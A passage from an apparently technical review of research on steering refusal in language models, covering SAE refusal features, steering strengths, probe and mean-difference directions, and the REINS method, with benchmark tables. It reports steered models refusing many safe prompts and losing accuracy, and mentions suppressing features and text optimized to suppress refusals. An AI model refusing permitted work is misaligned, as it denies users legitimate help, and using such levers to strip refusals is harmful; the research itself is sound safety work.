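In another test, the team changed one group of features at a time and checked whether the model still refused. The refusal features had much more influence than the harm features, which had little effect in Llama. While changing the harm features, the researchers held the refusal features at their original values, which blocked the main route by which harm features could affect the reply. The result suggests that harm features have little direct influence in Llama, but it doesn't show that they are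 unimportant when the refusal features are free to change.

The names of the two groups also depend on how the team defined them. A general "this is dangerous" feature would appear in all seven categories, so it would count as a refusal feature. The definitions separate general features from category-specific ones, which may only partly match the distinction between refusal and harm.

Even with these limits, the results explain how a feature can detect danger very well and still steer poorly. A feature that is active on the word "bomb" causes refusal only if later layers pass its signal on to the features that produce refusals. Lee, Breck and Arditi added harm-related features to the prompt at layer 5, early enough to give later layers a good chance of doing this. Adding them near the end of the model would leave few layers to pass the signal on. The relevant signal may also differ between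 models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compared four models and found that refusal in one depended on broad moral content rather than harm specifically, while the result for another was unclear.

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found that some features involved in refusal stay inactive until others are suppressed, so searching only among active features can miss them.

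### What text the SAE was trained on

No selection method can find a refusal feature that the SAE never learned. Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, with the same settings and 32,768 features each. They trained one on 400 million tokens of the Pile, which is largely web text, and the other on the same number of tokens from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations.

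By the usual measures, the difference was moderate. On chat text, the chat-trained SAE used 57 active features per token and explained 81% of the variance in activations, while the web-trained SAE used 75 and explained 75%. The difference was much larger for refusal. The team computed a mean difference from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then passed the same activations through each SAE. The decoder's offset cancels in the subtraction, which leaves a sum over features:

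r ≈ (z̄₁⁺ − z̄₁⁻)d₁ + (z̄₂⁺ − z̄₂⁻)d₂ + …

Here z̄ⱼ⁺ and z̄ⱼ⁻ are the average activations of feature j on harmful and harmless instructions. If only a few of the differences are large, a few features account for most of the refusal direction. The team kept the features with the largest differences, refitted their weights and measured how closely the result matched r. The web-trained SAE needed more than 32 features to match r better than a single feature from the chat-trained SAE did.

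The chat-trained features were also easier to interpret. The two with the largest positive weights were active on the template tokens between a harmful request and the refusal. In the web-trained SAE, the top feature was often active at the end of an assistant's reply, and the second on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web-trained feature most similar to the refusal direction was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seemed to represent mentions of harm more than refusal. In a test that removed one direction at a time, the best chat-trained feature affected refusals about as much as the mean difference, while the best web-trained feature affected them less.

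Kissane and colleagues suggest that web text contains many mentions of harm but few harmful requests to an assistant, so an SAE with a limited number of features gains little by using one for such requests. The training text mattered more than the version of the model. An SAE trained on chat text with the base model's activations reproduced the refusal direction better than one trained on web text with the chat model's activations.

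This evidence comes from one very small model and one SAE per condition, so chance differences in training could have contributed to the result. However, the team mentions that the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B was also spread over many features of an SAE trained on general text.

He and colleagues trained their Qwen3 SAEs only on educational web pages but still found a usable refusal feature. In Qwen3 1.7B, adding it raised refusal of XSTest's unsafe prompts from 59.5% to 76.0%, and of its safe prompts from 4.4% to 9.6%. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a feature can increase refusals without accounting for most of the refusal direction. He and colleagues also used larger models, JumpReLU and at least 5 billion training tokens, any of which could have helped. An SAE trained on web text can have a useful refusal feature, but training on chat text seems to make a clean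 one more likely.

### Predicting how much steering a feature needs

Researchers still have to test each candidate feature at several steering strengths. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) asked whether the SAE's decoder directions could predict which features need the least steering. They measured the steering a feature needs as the lowest tested strength that raised refusal by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts.

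Their main predictor was neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbours. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 10 units of one also moves the activation by 4 units along the other. A feature surrounded by other refusal-related features should therefore need less strength. The table gives the rank correlation between density and the required strength, leaving out features that never reached the threshold:

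| Model and layer | SAE features | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 16,384 | −0.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 65,536 | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 16,384 | −0.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | 16,384 | −0.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 16,384 | −0.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 16,384 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 131,072 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 131,072 | −0.22 |
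| Qwen3 8B, layer 18 | 32,768 | About 0 |

Features in crowded regions needed less steering strength in Gemma and, to a smaller extent, in Llama. This relationship disappeared at layer 24 of the smaller Gemma model, where steering often made the text incoherent. In Qwen3, crowding did not predict the required strength, and the features that never reached the threshold tended to be in more crowded regions, the opposite of what the explanation implies. The Qwen3 and Llama SAEs use a Top-k variant that limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens. Khan and colleagues suspect that this weakens the relationship, but the cause is unclear because the model and the SAE type changed together.

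The predictions are good enough to decide which features to test first, but not to set the steering strength. A regression using density and two other measures explained at most 7% of the variation in the logarithm of the required strength on held-out features. This is partly because the team tried only eight nonzero strengths and their keyword matcher found just 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified.

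Features that need little strength may also have more side effects. Adding a feature from a crowded region moves activations along all its neighbours, some of which may have nothing to do with refusal. Duan measured how consistently 300 features in each of four models changed the output and how much they disturbed other features. Crowding was the strongest predictor of these side effects in GPT-2 small, but other measures predicted them better in the other three models. Duan did not study refusal, and Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, so it is unknown whether the refusal features that need the least strength also cause the most over-refusal.

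## Effects of amplifying refusal features

Amplifying a feature that makes a model refuse harmful prompts may also make it refuse safe ones or get more ordinary questions wrong. O'Brien and colleagues (November 2024, revised 2025) measured all three effects in Phi-3 Mini while trying to make the model safer without retraining it. Amplifying one feature sharply raised refusal of harmful prompts, but at the higher of their two main strengths the model also refused most safe prompts in one test set and lost about half its accuracy on two general benchmarks.

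### Finding the feature

The team trained an SAE at every sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini and chose layer 6 because its SAE had by far the lowest training loss. This SAE has 24,576 features, 32 of them active on each token. About 86% of its training examples came from web text and most of the rest from chatbot conversations.

The team selected 52 candidate features that were active on at least two tokens of a single reply, in which Phi-3 Mini refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. They clamped each feature to 12 in turn and measured refusals on a random sample of 250 WildGuard prompts. Only eight features raised refusal of unsafe prompts by more than five percentage points, and 39 did not raise it at all. A feature's activity during a refusal was therefore weak evidence that amplifying it would cause refusals.

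Two features had much larger effects than the others. Feature 22373 raised refusal of unsafe prompts in the sample from 58% to 97%, and of safe prompts from 6% to 65%. With Feature 20528, the rates were 84% for unsafe prompts and 18% for safe ones. The team used Feature 22373 for its main experiments because it had the strongest effect on unsafe prompts, although Feature 20528 was more specific to them. The headline results therefore come from a feature that also causes refusal of many safe prompts.

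### Refusals and accuracy at two strengths

O'Brien and colleagues compared clamping with two alternatives. One was a system prompt that told the model not to produce harmful content and to refuse further interaction with users who kept pressing it. The other, attention steering, made 64 of the model's attention heads give more weight to that system prompt. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused and the accuracy on each benchmark:

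| Setup | WildGuard unsafe | WildGuard safe | XSTest safe | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 21.6 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| System prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 55.2 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 83.5 |
| Attention steering | 91.6 | 56.4 | 71.5 | 56.3 | 63.8 | 69.1 |
| Feature 22373 at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 45.6 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |
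| Feature 20528 at 12 | 79.1 | 19.5 | 34.4 | 57.5 | 55.2 | 76.9 |

Clamping Feature 22373 at 10 raised refusal of unsafe WildGuard prompts by 32 points and of safe ones by 35. Raising the clamp to 12 gave a much worse tradeoff. The model refused another 5% of the unsafe prompts and another 28% of the safe ones, while MMLU scores fell by a further 23 points and GSM8K scores by 34. Few unsafe prompts were left to refuse by then, so most of the additional refusals were of safe prompts.

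The system prompt had almost no effect on accuracy, but it produced a much smaller gain on unsafe WildGuard prompts. It caused fewer wrongful refusals than clamping Feature 22373 on WildGuard but more on XSTest. In longer conversations that gradually led the model towards a harmful reply, the system prompt helped about as much on average as clamping the feature at 12.

Attention steering raised refusal of unsafe WildGuard prompts to almost the same level as clamping at 10. The two methods also had similar MMLU and GSM8K scores, so large accuracy losses are not unique to SAE steering. Clamping caused less over-refusal on both test sets.

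Clamping both features at 12 made the model refuse 98.8% of unsafe WildGuard prompts and 90.3% of safe ones. MMLU fell to 26.0%, about what guessing among four options would give, and GSM8K fell to 8.3%.

### Why accuracy fell

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's answers, so refusals do not explain its lower benchmark scores. In a typical error, the model answered that 270 flats were empty in a building with 120 flats.

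On MMLU, the steered model chose option C far more often than any other, although the correct answers are spread almost evenly across the four letters. A model that answered a quarter of the questions at its normal accuracy and chose C for the rest would score about 36%, as Phi-3 Mini did at a clamp of 12. A strong bias toward C could therefore explain most of the loss even if much of the underlying knowledge was intact, though this calculation doesn't prove that the model worked that way.

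Accuracy also fell on harmless subjects, from 81% to 27% in world history and from 89% to 41% in marketing. In college mathematics it fell only from 35% to 30%, but this halved the margin over guessing.

Clamping the feature caused nearly all of the loss, whether or not the steered runs included the SAE's reconstruction error. When activations were rebuilt with the SAE but not steered, MMLU fell by only 2.3 points to 66.5%, while TruthfulQA rose to 66.3% and GSM8K to 85.7%. The paper is inconsistent about whether the steered runs included the error. According to the main text, the team combined it with the steered reconstruction, but the appendix describes this step as optional.

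To check whether amplifying refusal features is unusually harmful to performance, the team amplified Feature 216, which made the model write about Western philosophy. Benchmark accuracy fell at least as much as with the refusal feature, so the loss is not specific to making a model safer. A request for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles produced the claim that the philosopher Alan Turing had created them, and a question about cancelling a mobile subscription led to a discussion of Kant.

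In the initial search, Feature 216 increased measured refusal of safe prompts from 6% to 30% and reduced measured refusal of unsafe prompts to 34%. The WildGuard classifier may have counted philosophical digressions as refusals. If so, some of the over-refusal attributed to Feature 22373 could also be replies that failed to answer the question without refusing it.

The philosophy control used the same SAE, layer and clamping method, so it cannot distinguish harm specific to SAE features from harm that any push of that size at layer 6 would cause. Testing a random direction of the same length would help. He and colleagues ran a related control in Qwen3 4B with a randomly chosen SAE feature, and refusal of unsafe XSTest prompts, measured by their phrase matcher, fell from 68.5% to 2.3%. They rightly take this as evidence that the choice of feature matters, but such a large effect from a random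 feature also suggests that the push was strong enough to disrupt the model's replies in general.

O'Brien and colleagues also multiplied Feature 22373 instead of clamping it. At a factor of 100, accuracy barely changed, but refusal of safe XSTest prompts rose from 21.6% to 32.8%. Refusal of unsafe prompts stayed at 90.5%. The feature probably responds to the alarming words in XSTest's safe prompts, so amplifying its existing signal increases over-refusal.

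At a factor of 500, MMLU accuracy fell to 1.8%, far below guessing, which implies that most answers were invalid. Multiplying a value of zero has no effect, so the feature must have had a nonzero value on ordinary exam questions. The team multiplied the value before the SAE's final selection of active features, so it could have been too small for the feature to count as active normally.

### The Llama replication

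O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment in Llama 3.1 8B with another layer-6 SAE. Their main text reports one strength and concludes that the same trade-off appears. An appendix covers more strengths and gives a more encouraging picture. These are the percentages for Feature 28305, the better of the two features they tested:

| Clamp | WildGuard unsafe refused | WildGuard safe refused | XSTest safe refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
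|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 3.1 | 8.0 | 68.0 | 78.9 |
| 1.0 | 67.5 | 5.4 | 8.4 | 66.8 | 83.9 |
| 1.5 | 72.8 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 65.6 | 81.4 |
| 2.0 | 76.5 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 63.4 | 76.6 |
| 2.5 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 8.0 | 59.1 | 60.7 |
| 3.0 | 82.2 | 16.2 | 9.6 | 53.1 | 7.1 |
| 4.0 | 84.5 | 25.0 | 15.2 | 40.0 | 0.4 |

At a strength of 1.5, Llama's refusal rate rose by 13 points on unsafe WildGuard prompts and by only about 4 points on safe ones. Its MMLU score fell by 2.4 points, its GSM8K score rose slightly, and over-refusal on XSTest did not increase. The paper's abstract describes "a fundamental tension" between steering for safety and general capability, but in Llama most of the loss in capability appeared only at higher strengths.

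For the clamp of 2.5, the table in the main text lists Llama's refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts as 60.65%, the same number as the GSM8K score beside it. This is almost certainly a copying error, because the appendix gives 8.0%, which fits the neighbouring rows. Anyone relying on the main table would think that Llama's over-refusal was severe.

GSM8K accuracy collapsed between clamp strengths of 2.0 and 3.0, while MMLU accuracy declined more gradually. One likely reason is that GSM8K requires many correct steps in a row, and a clamp applied at every token can disrupt any of them, whereas an MMLU answer is a single letter.

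High refusal rates can be misleading, as they were for the second Llama feature. When the team clamped Feature 22992 at 4, the classifier counted 88% of responses to unsafe WildGuard prompts as refusals, but TruthfulQA accuracy was 0.2%. The model had to label statements true or false on that test, so guessing would have scored much higher, and the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Some of the recorded refusals may also have been incoherent text.

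Gentler steering did little damage to Phi-3 Mini's benchmark performance. With Features 22373 and 20528 both clamped at 4, the model scored 65.8% on MMLU and 84.5% on GSM8K, and it became considerably more resistant to strings of text optimized to suppress refusals. O'Brien and colleagues do not report over-refusal rates at this setting, so it is unclear whether the steering also made the model refuse harmless prompts.

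### How far the result generalizes

Both experiments used a fairly small SAE at layer 6, which was chosen for its low training loss. A low loss means that the SAE reconstructs activations well, but not necessarily that its features steer well. Layer 6 is also only about 19% of the way through Phi-3 Mini, earlier than any of the layers Arditi and colleagues selected for their 13 models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a larger SAE might contain finer features and allow more precise steering.

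Over-refusal also occurs at later layers and without clamping. He and colleagues added a feature's decoder direction as a fixed vector at layer 19 of Qwen3 4B. Refusal of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 40.5% to 54.9%, while refusal of safe ones rose from 4.4% to 30.7%. Refusal also rose from 3.2% to 51.6% on XSTest's safe prompts and from 0.8% to 28.5% on everyday Alpaca instructions. However, the team wanted the model to refuse every request, harmful or harmless, so it had no reason to look for a more selective feature or a lower steering strength. It also ran no capability benchmarks on the steered models.

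Weaker evidence suggests that amplifying refusal features at later layers also reduces capability. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, worked mainly with an SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They report that a mean-difference direction preserves capability better than SAE features when the aim is to add refusals. Their SAEs come from public collections, so the problem is probably not specific to the SAEs that O'Brien and colleagues trained.

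The size of the effect probably varies a lot between settings. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites work by Ronge and colleagues, who found that the effects of feature steering in Llama 3.1 depended heavily on the layer, strength and context. The exact losses in Phi-3 Mini are therefore a poor guide to those in another model. However, over-refusal has appeared in several models, and both Phi-3 Mini and Llama had large accuracy losses at high steering strengths.

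### REINS

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *REINS* that amplifying refusal features is too weak when the model already strongly favours a harmful reply. Their method also suppresses features that support that reply. They tested it mainly on Qwen3.5 4B Base, with an SAE at every layer.

To choose refusal features, they compared average activations on three kinds of text: refusals, ordinary answers, and the model's own unsteered replies to harmful prompts. Feature j starts with the score

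Δⱼ = mean on refusals − max(mean on ordinary answers, mean on replies to harmful prompts)

For example, a feature that averages 5 on refusals and 4 on ordinary answers scores at most 1. One that averages 3 on refusals and 0.5 on both other kinds of reply scores 2.5. The subtraction removes features common in any assistant reply. The method then gives extra weight to later layers and to features whose usual contexts look like refusals.

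In the 4B model, Ding and colleagues kept only two refusal features and added them during the first eight tokens of the reply. For each prompt, they also set 12 features that supported the harmful reply to zero throughout the response. Combining the two interventions worked better than using either alone. Adding the refusal features alone increased refusals but left many harmful replies, while zeroing the other features alone mostly produced safe replies that did not explicitly refuse.

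The test set, GUISE, contains 900 harmful requests presented as plausible tasks, such as fiction or professional work, each paired with a safe request on a similar subject. On the harmful prompts held back for testing, REINS raised explicit refusals from 3.7% to 63.7%. The starting rate was low partly because the team had revised prompts that this model did not initially answer harmfully. In an instruction-tuned model, Gemma 3 1B, refusals rose only from 3.0% to 21.3%.

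REINS also raised over-refusal on the safe counterparts from 3.7% to 22.3%. Normal replies fell from 88.3% to 66.7%, and the replies that were neither normal nor refusals were unusable text. Steering only the prompts that a detector flagged reduced over-refusal to 4.7%. The ratio of useful to wrongful refusals looks better than in Phi-3 Mini, but the test may be easier. Many of the safe counterparts are plainly harmless questions, such as how filmmakers can legitimately build support for a crowdfunding campaign, whereas XSTest's safe prompts are meant to sound dangerous.

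Ding and colleagues' claim that REINS largely preserves general capability holds only for their multiple-choice tests. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 40.0% to 35.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Steering changed 26.4% of answers on these tests, more than the fall in accuracy suggests. On MT-Bench, which rates open-ended conversation, the score fell from 7.25 to 3.15. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 41.7% to 21.4%.

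Amplifying refusal features only at the start of a reply did not prevent serious damage to free text. The method also suppressed other features throughout the reply, which may have caused much of the damage. The open-ended scores cover only the combined method, so they cannot separate the effects of amplification and suppression.

Ding and colleagues also compare REINS with a baseline called Refusal-SAE, which they attribute to O'Brien and colleagues. The baseline suppresses 40 features that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues amplified features found in a refusal. The baseline's poor results are therefore not evidence about the original method.

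### Predicting side effects before steering

Finding a damaging feature by running full benchmarks is slow. In June 2026, Duan tested whether an SAE feature's properties could predict its side effects before anyone steered with it. For each feature, Duan added the decoder direction at a strength of 1 to the last token of Wikipedia passages.

Duan used two measures. The first, stability, is whether a feature changes the model's output in a consistent direction. Let Δᵢ be the change in the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities, for passage i, and let Δ̄ be the average change over all passages. Then:

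stability = average of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

The second measure, collateral, is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the logits. If steering changes 20 later features and changes the logits by 10, collateral is 2. Dividing by the logit change keeps weak features from getting a low score just because they have little effect.

A regression then predicted both measures from properties such as crowding, how often a feature is active with others, and how strongly it directly affects the output. For the number of later features disturbed, the rank correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.61 in Pythia 70M, 0.56 in GPT-2 small and 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B.

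For a more practical test, Duan ranked features that the regression had not seen and steered with those it predicted to be cleanest and messiest, on new passages:

| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
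| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

The predicted-clean features were significantly better on both stability and collateral only in GPT-2 small. In Pythia they were more stable, and they had about 26% less collateral in Llama but only 4% less in Gemma. When Duan repeated the Llama experiment with an SAE four times as wide, the regression still made useful predictions, but choosing features with it helped less reliably.

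Stability was low in both larger models, even for the features predicted to be clean. A score near 0.2 means that the same addition changed the output quite differently from one passage to another. A feature that seems to work as intended on a few test prompts could therefore have other effects on different prompts.

For refusal, these predictions could help decide which candidates to test first, but they cannot replace tests of over-refusal and accuracy. Duan's study used gentle pushes that affected one token, so it did not test full replies. In GPT-2 small, the advantage in collateral had already weakened when the strength rose from 1 to 2. O'Brien and colleagues clamped features at every token, and Llama's GSM8K score fell from 76.6% to 7.1% when the clamp rose from 2 to 3. Measurements at one low strength would probably miss such a sudden drop.

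## Linear probe weights as steering directions

Researchers can add the weights of a linear probe to the residual stream just as they add a mean difference. The probe is trained only to separate two groups of activations, and its training doesn't measure how adding the weights affects the model's behaviour. The direction that detects a concept best may therefore not be the one that changes behaviour most, and in experiments on truthfulness and sentiment it almost never was.

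### How a probe learns its weights

The usual probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, sums the results, adds an offset b, and turns the total into a probability:

P(harmful | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The weights w give the steering direction. The offset b sets the threshold between the groups, which is useful for deciding when to steer but is not part of the steering vector.

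A probe starts out close to the mean difference. If training begins with w and b at zero, the probe gives every prompt a probability of one half. With equal numbers of harmful prompts (y = 1) and harmless ones (y = 0), n in all, the first step then moves w in proportion to

(1/n) × sum of (yᵢ − ½)hᵢ = ¼(μ₊ − μ₋)

The first training step points the probe's weights exactly along the mean difference. Later steps turn the weights away from that direction to correct the examples it classifies badly. A probe trained only briefly, or with a strong penalty on large weights, therefore stays near the mean difference.

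With a weak penalty on the weights, the probe's direction depends heavily on the training prompts. Activations have thousands of dimensions and most contrast sets have a few hundred prompts, so many different directions separate the training examples perfectly. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, logistic regression approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the groups' nearest examples. A support vector machine (SVM), another common linear classifier, is trained to find this same direction. Two papers that both steer with "a probe" may therefore use quite different vectors.

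Probe weights and mean differences sometimes point in nearly the same direction, so the choice between them hardly matters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compared logistic regression weights with mean differences at every layer. For compassion, the average cosine similarity was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, where honest and dishonest activations overlapped more. Departing from the mean difference helps a probe more when the averages alone separate the groups poorly, a point Braun also makes.

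### Fisher's discriminant

Fisher's linear discriminant is a probe with an exact formula, which makes it easier to see how detection and steering come apart. It is the direction along which the two groups are furthest apart relative to their spread. With Δμ for the mean difference (r in the earlier formulas) and Σ for the within-class covariance, it maximizes

(w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

The numerator is the squared gap between the averages after projection onto w, and the denominator is the variance of the projected values within a group. For groups of equal size, the ratio is the square of d′. Setting its gradient to zero gives Σw ∝ Δμ, and therefore

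w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

The inverse covariance lowers the weight on directions along which examples with the same label vary a lot. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) note in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* that if activations varied equally in every direction, the discriminant would point along the mean difference.

Given enough data, logistic regression finds the same direction, provided that both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance. The log-odds that an activation is harmful are then

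log(P(harmful | h) / P(harmless | h)) = (Σ⁻¹Δμ)·h + constant

because the terms that are quadratic in h are identical for both groups and cancel. Under these assumptions no other score has a higher AUROC, so Σ⁻¹Δμ is the best possible detector. Some researchers also steer with it directly. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from the same ratio and uses the result to push a model's reasoning from fallacy towards truth.

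### A good detector that steers badly

Suppose that activations have two numbers and that harmful and harmless prompts differ only in the first, so Δμ = (1, 0). Within each group, both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The first might reflect both harm and formality, for example, and the second formality alone. Then

Σ = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1]

Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1, −0.9) / 0.19

so the discriminant is proportional to (1, −0.9). It gives a large weight to a number that is the same on average in both groups. That number is useful because it measures most of the noise in the first one. If a prompt scores high on both, its formality probably explains the high first number, and subtracting 0.9 times the second removes that influence.

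The improvement in detection is large. Projecting onto Δμ gives a gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so d′ = 1 and the AUROC is about 0.76. Projecting onto (1, −0.9) gives the same gap of 1, but the variance falls to

1 − 2(0.9)(0.9) + 0.81 = 0.19

and the standard deviation to 0.44. This raises d′ to 2.29 and the AUROC to about 0.95.

However, steering along the discriminant also changes the second number, which has nothing to do with harm. Adding (1, −0.9) to the average harmless activation raises the first number by 1, as intended, but lowers the second by 0.9. This puts the second number about two standard deviations from its usual value for harmful prompts with the same first number. Adding the mean difference instead would give exactly the average harmful activation. An SAE feature's encoder and decoder differ for the same reason.

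The covariance also provides a way back from the detector to the mean difference. Multiplying the discriminant by Σ gives

Σ(1, −0.9) = (1 − 0.81, 0.9 − 0.9) = (0.19, 0)

which points along Δμ again. The covariance of all the activations together, which requires no labels, works too. With π as the share of harmful examples, it equals Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ, and multiplying it by Σ⁻¹Δμ gives

(1 + π(1 − π) ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ) Δμ

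The bracket is a number (2.3 in the example, with groups of equal size), so the corrected vector points in the same direction as the mean difference. Researchers who interpret brain scans use this correction because a classifier can give a large weight to a brain region that is unrelated to the task but helps cancel noise.

The example assumes that the first number controls the model's behavior and the second has no effect on it. In a real model, the mean difference may itself contain correlated features that don't affect refusal, and part of the discriminant's extra push may be useful.

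### The directions in between

Computing a discriminant from real activations runs into a practical problem. Σ has several thousand rows and columns, and an estimate from fewer examples than that has no inverse. The standard remedy is to add a constant λ to each variance:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix. A larger λ makes the covariance matter less, so the direction turns from the discriminant towards the mean difference. In the two-number example, w_λ is proportional to (1 + λ, −0.9):

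| λ | Direction | AUROC | Cosine with the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.90) | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 10 | (1, −0.08) | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Infinite | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1.00 |

Detection is best at λ = 0 here because the covariance is known exactly. When the covariance is estimated from too few examples, a very small λ keeps only the part of the mean difference that lies in directions where the training examples within each group do not vary. New examples probably do vary in those directions, so this part is unreliable. *Refusal Steering* applies the same kind of correction to refusal by using a ridge-adjusted mean difference.

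*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, November 2026) measured both detection and steering across this whole family. Earlier work, including AxBench, had mostly compared two fixed vectors, one from a trained probe and one from a mean difference.

### Detection and steering at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker used three instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, each at a layer 44% of the way through. Their two main concepts were truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA questions with true and false answers, and for sentiment, they used 2,000 positive and negative Yelp reviews. They computed the averages and the covariance on half of each dataset and tested on the other half.

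The family had 14 members, one for each of 13 values of λ plus the mean difference itself. λ was expressed as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per activation dimension, because typical variances differ so much between models. τ was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma.

Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so a fair comparison of directions has to control for strength. All directions were therefore compared at the same level of side effects, measured as the average KL divergence over 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. Each direction's strength was increased until its divergence matched the divergence that the mean difference caused at one fixed, fairly low strength.

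For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the most probable false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the log-odds of positive words over negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

The best detectors had a λ near τ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering peaked much closer to the mean difference, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. The table gives the best ranges for each model, counting every direction within one standard error of the best. Its last two columns give the steering effect as a percentage of what the mean difference achieved:

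| Concept and model | Best λ for detection | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect of the best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ–3τ | 316τ | 21% | 101% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ–316τ | 25% | 110% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 64% | 107% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 76% | 131% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 79% | 156% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ–32τ | 100% | 127% |

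They chose the best direction on one part of the test data and measured its effect on the other, to avoid picking one that did well only by chance.

Replacing the mean difference with the probe direction would reduce the steering effect for truthfulness by between a third and four fifths. For sentiment, the reduction was at most about a quarter, and directions between the two steered clearly better than the mean difference.

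The researchers then repeated the steering at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best detectors did, though in four of these the two ranges partly overlapped. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer in the intended direction at all. The 60 results are not fully independent, because neighbouring layers of one model are similar. Still, the pattern held in all three model families. It also held in the four cases where rotating activations towards a direction, instead of adding it, reached the same side effect.

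### Why the probe had less effect

A simple formula accounts for most of these results. Suppose that only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference changes the behaviour. Then

effect of w_λ / effect of Δμ ≈ (a_λ / a_Δμ) × cos(w_λ, Δμ)

where a is the strength at which each direction uses up its budget. The probes had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, so most of each push went elsewhere. They disturbed neutral text slightly less for a given strength, but this allowed them to push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, too little to compensate.

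For truthfulness in Llama, the formula predicts 38% of the mean difference's effect at λ = τ, but the measured value was 21%. At λ = 10τ, the predicted and measured values were both 74%. Across all 14 directions, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was at least 0.91 for every model and concept.

The formula underestimates the effect of the intermediate directions for sentiment. In Qwen at 100τ, it predicts an effect of 119%, but the measured effect was 151%. A component perpendicular to the mean difference must therefore also have changed the sentiment, so the mean difference is not always the best vector available.

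However, much of that advantage seems to come from a mismatch between texts. The sentiment directions were computed from the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the best direction's effect fell to 103% of the mean difference's in Llama, 99% in Gemma and 131% in Qwen. The probes also did worse, with 22 to 54% of the mean difference's effect at λ = τ. A covariance adjustment may help less when the texts match because the mean difference then contains fewer features that need removing.

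Matching the truthfulness texts produced one contrary result. In Gemma, the vector at λ = τ had 130% of the mean difference's effect, and the best direction had 187%. This is mainly because the mean difference's own effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 on the researchers' scale after they removed an instruction from the prompt. The best steering directions were still closer to the mean difference than the best detectors were.

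### How far this applies to refusal

The layer comparison covered truthfulness and sentiment, neither of which involves declining a request. The researchers also scored single words and fixed answers rather than whole replies. Their budget was small, at 0.0013 to 0.0028, compared with the limit of 0.1 that Arditi and colleagues set when they removed candidate directions. The best steering direction always had a λ of at least 3τ at budgets from a quarter of this size to four times it, but refusal steering may be considerably stronger than that.

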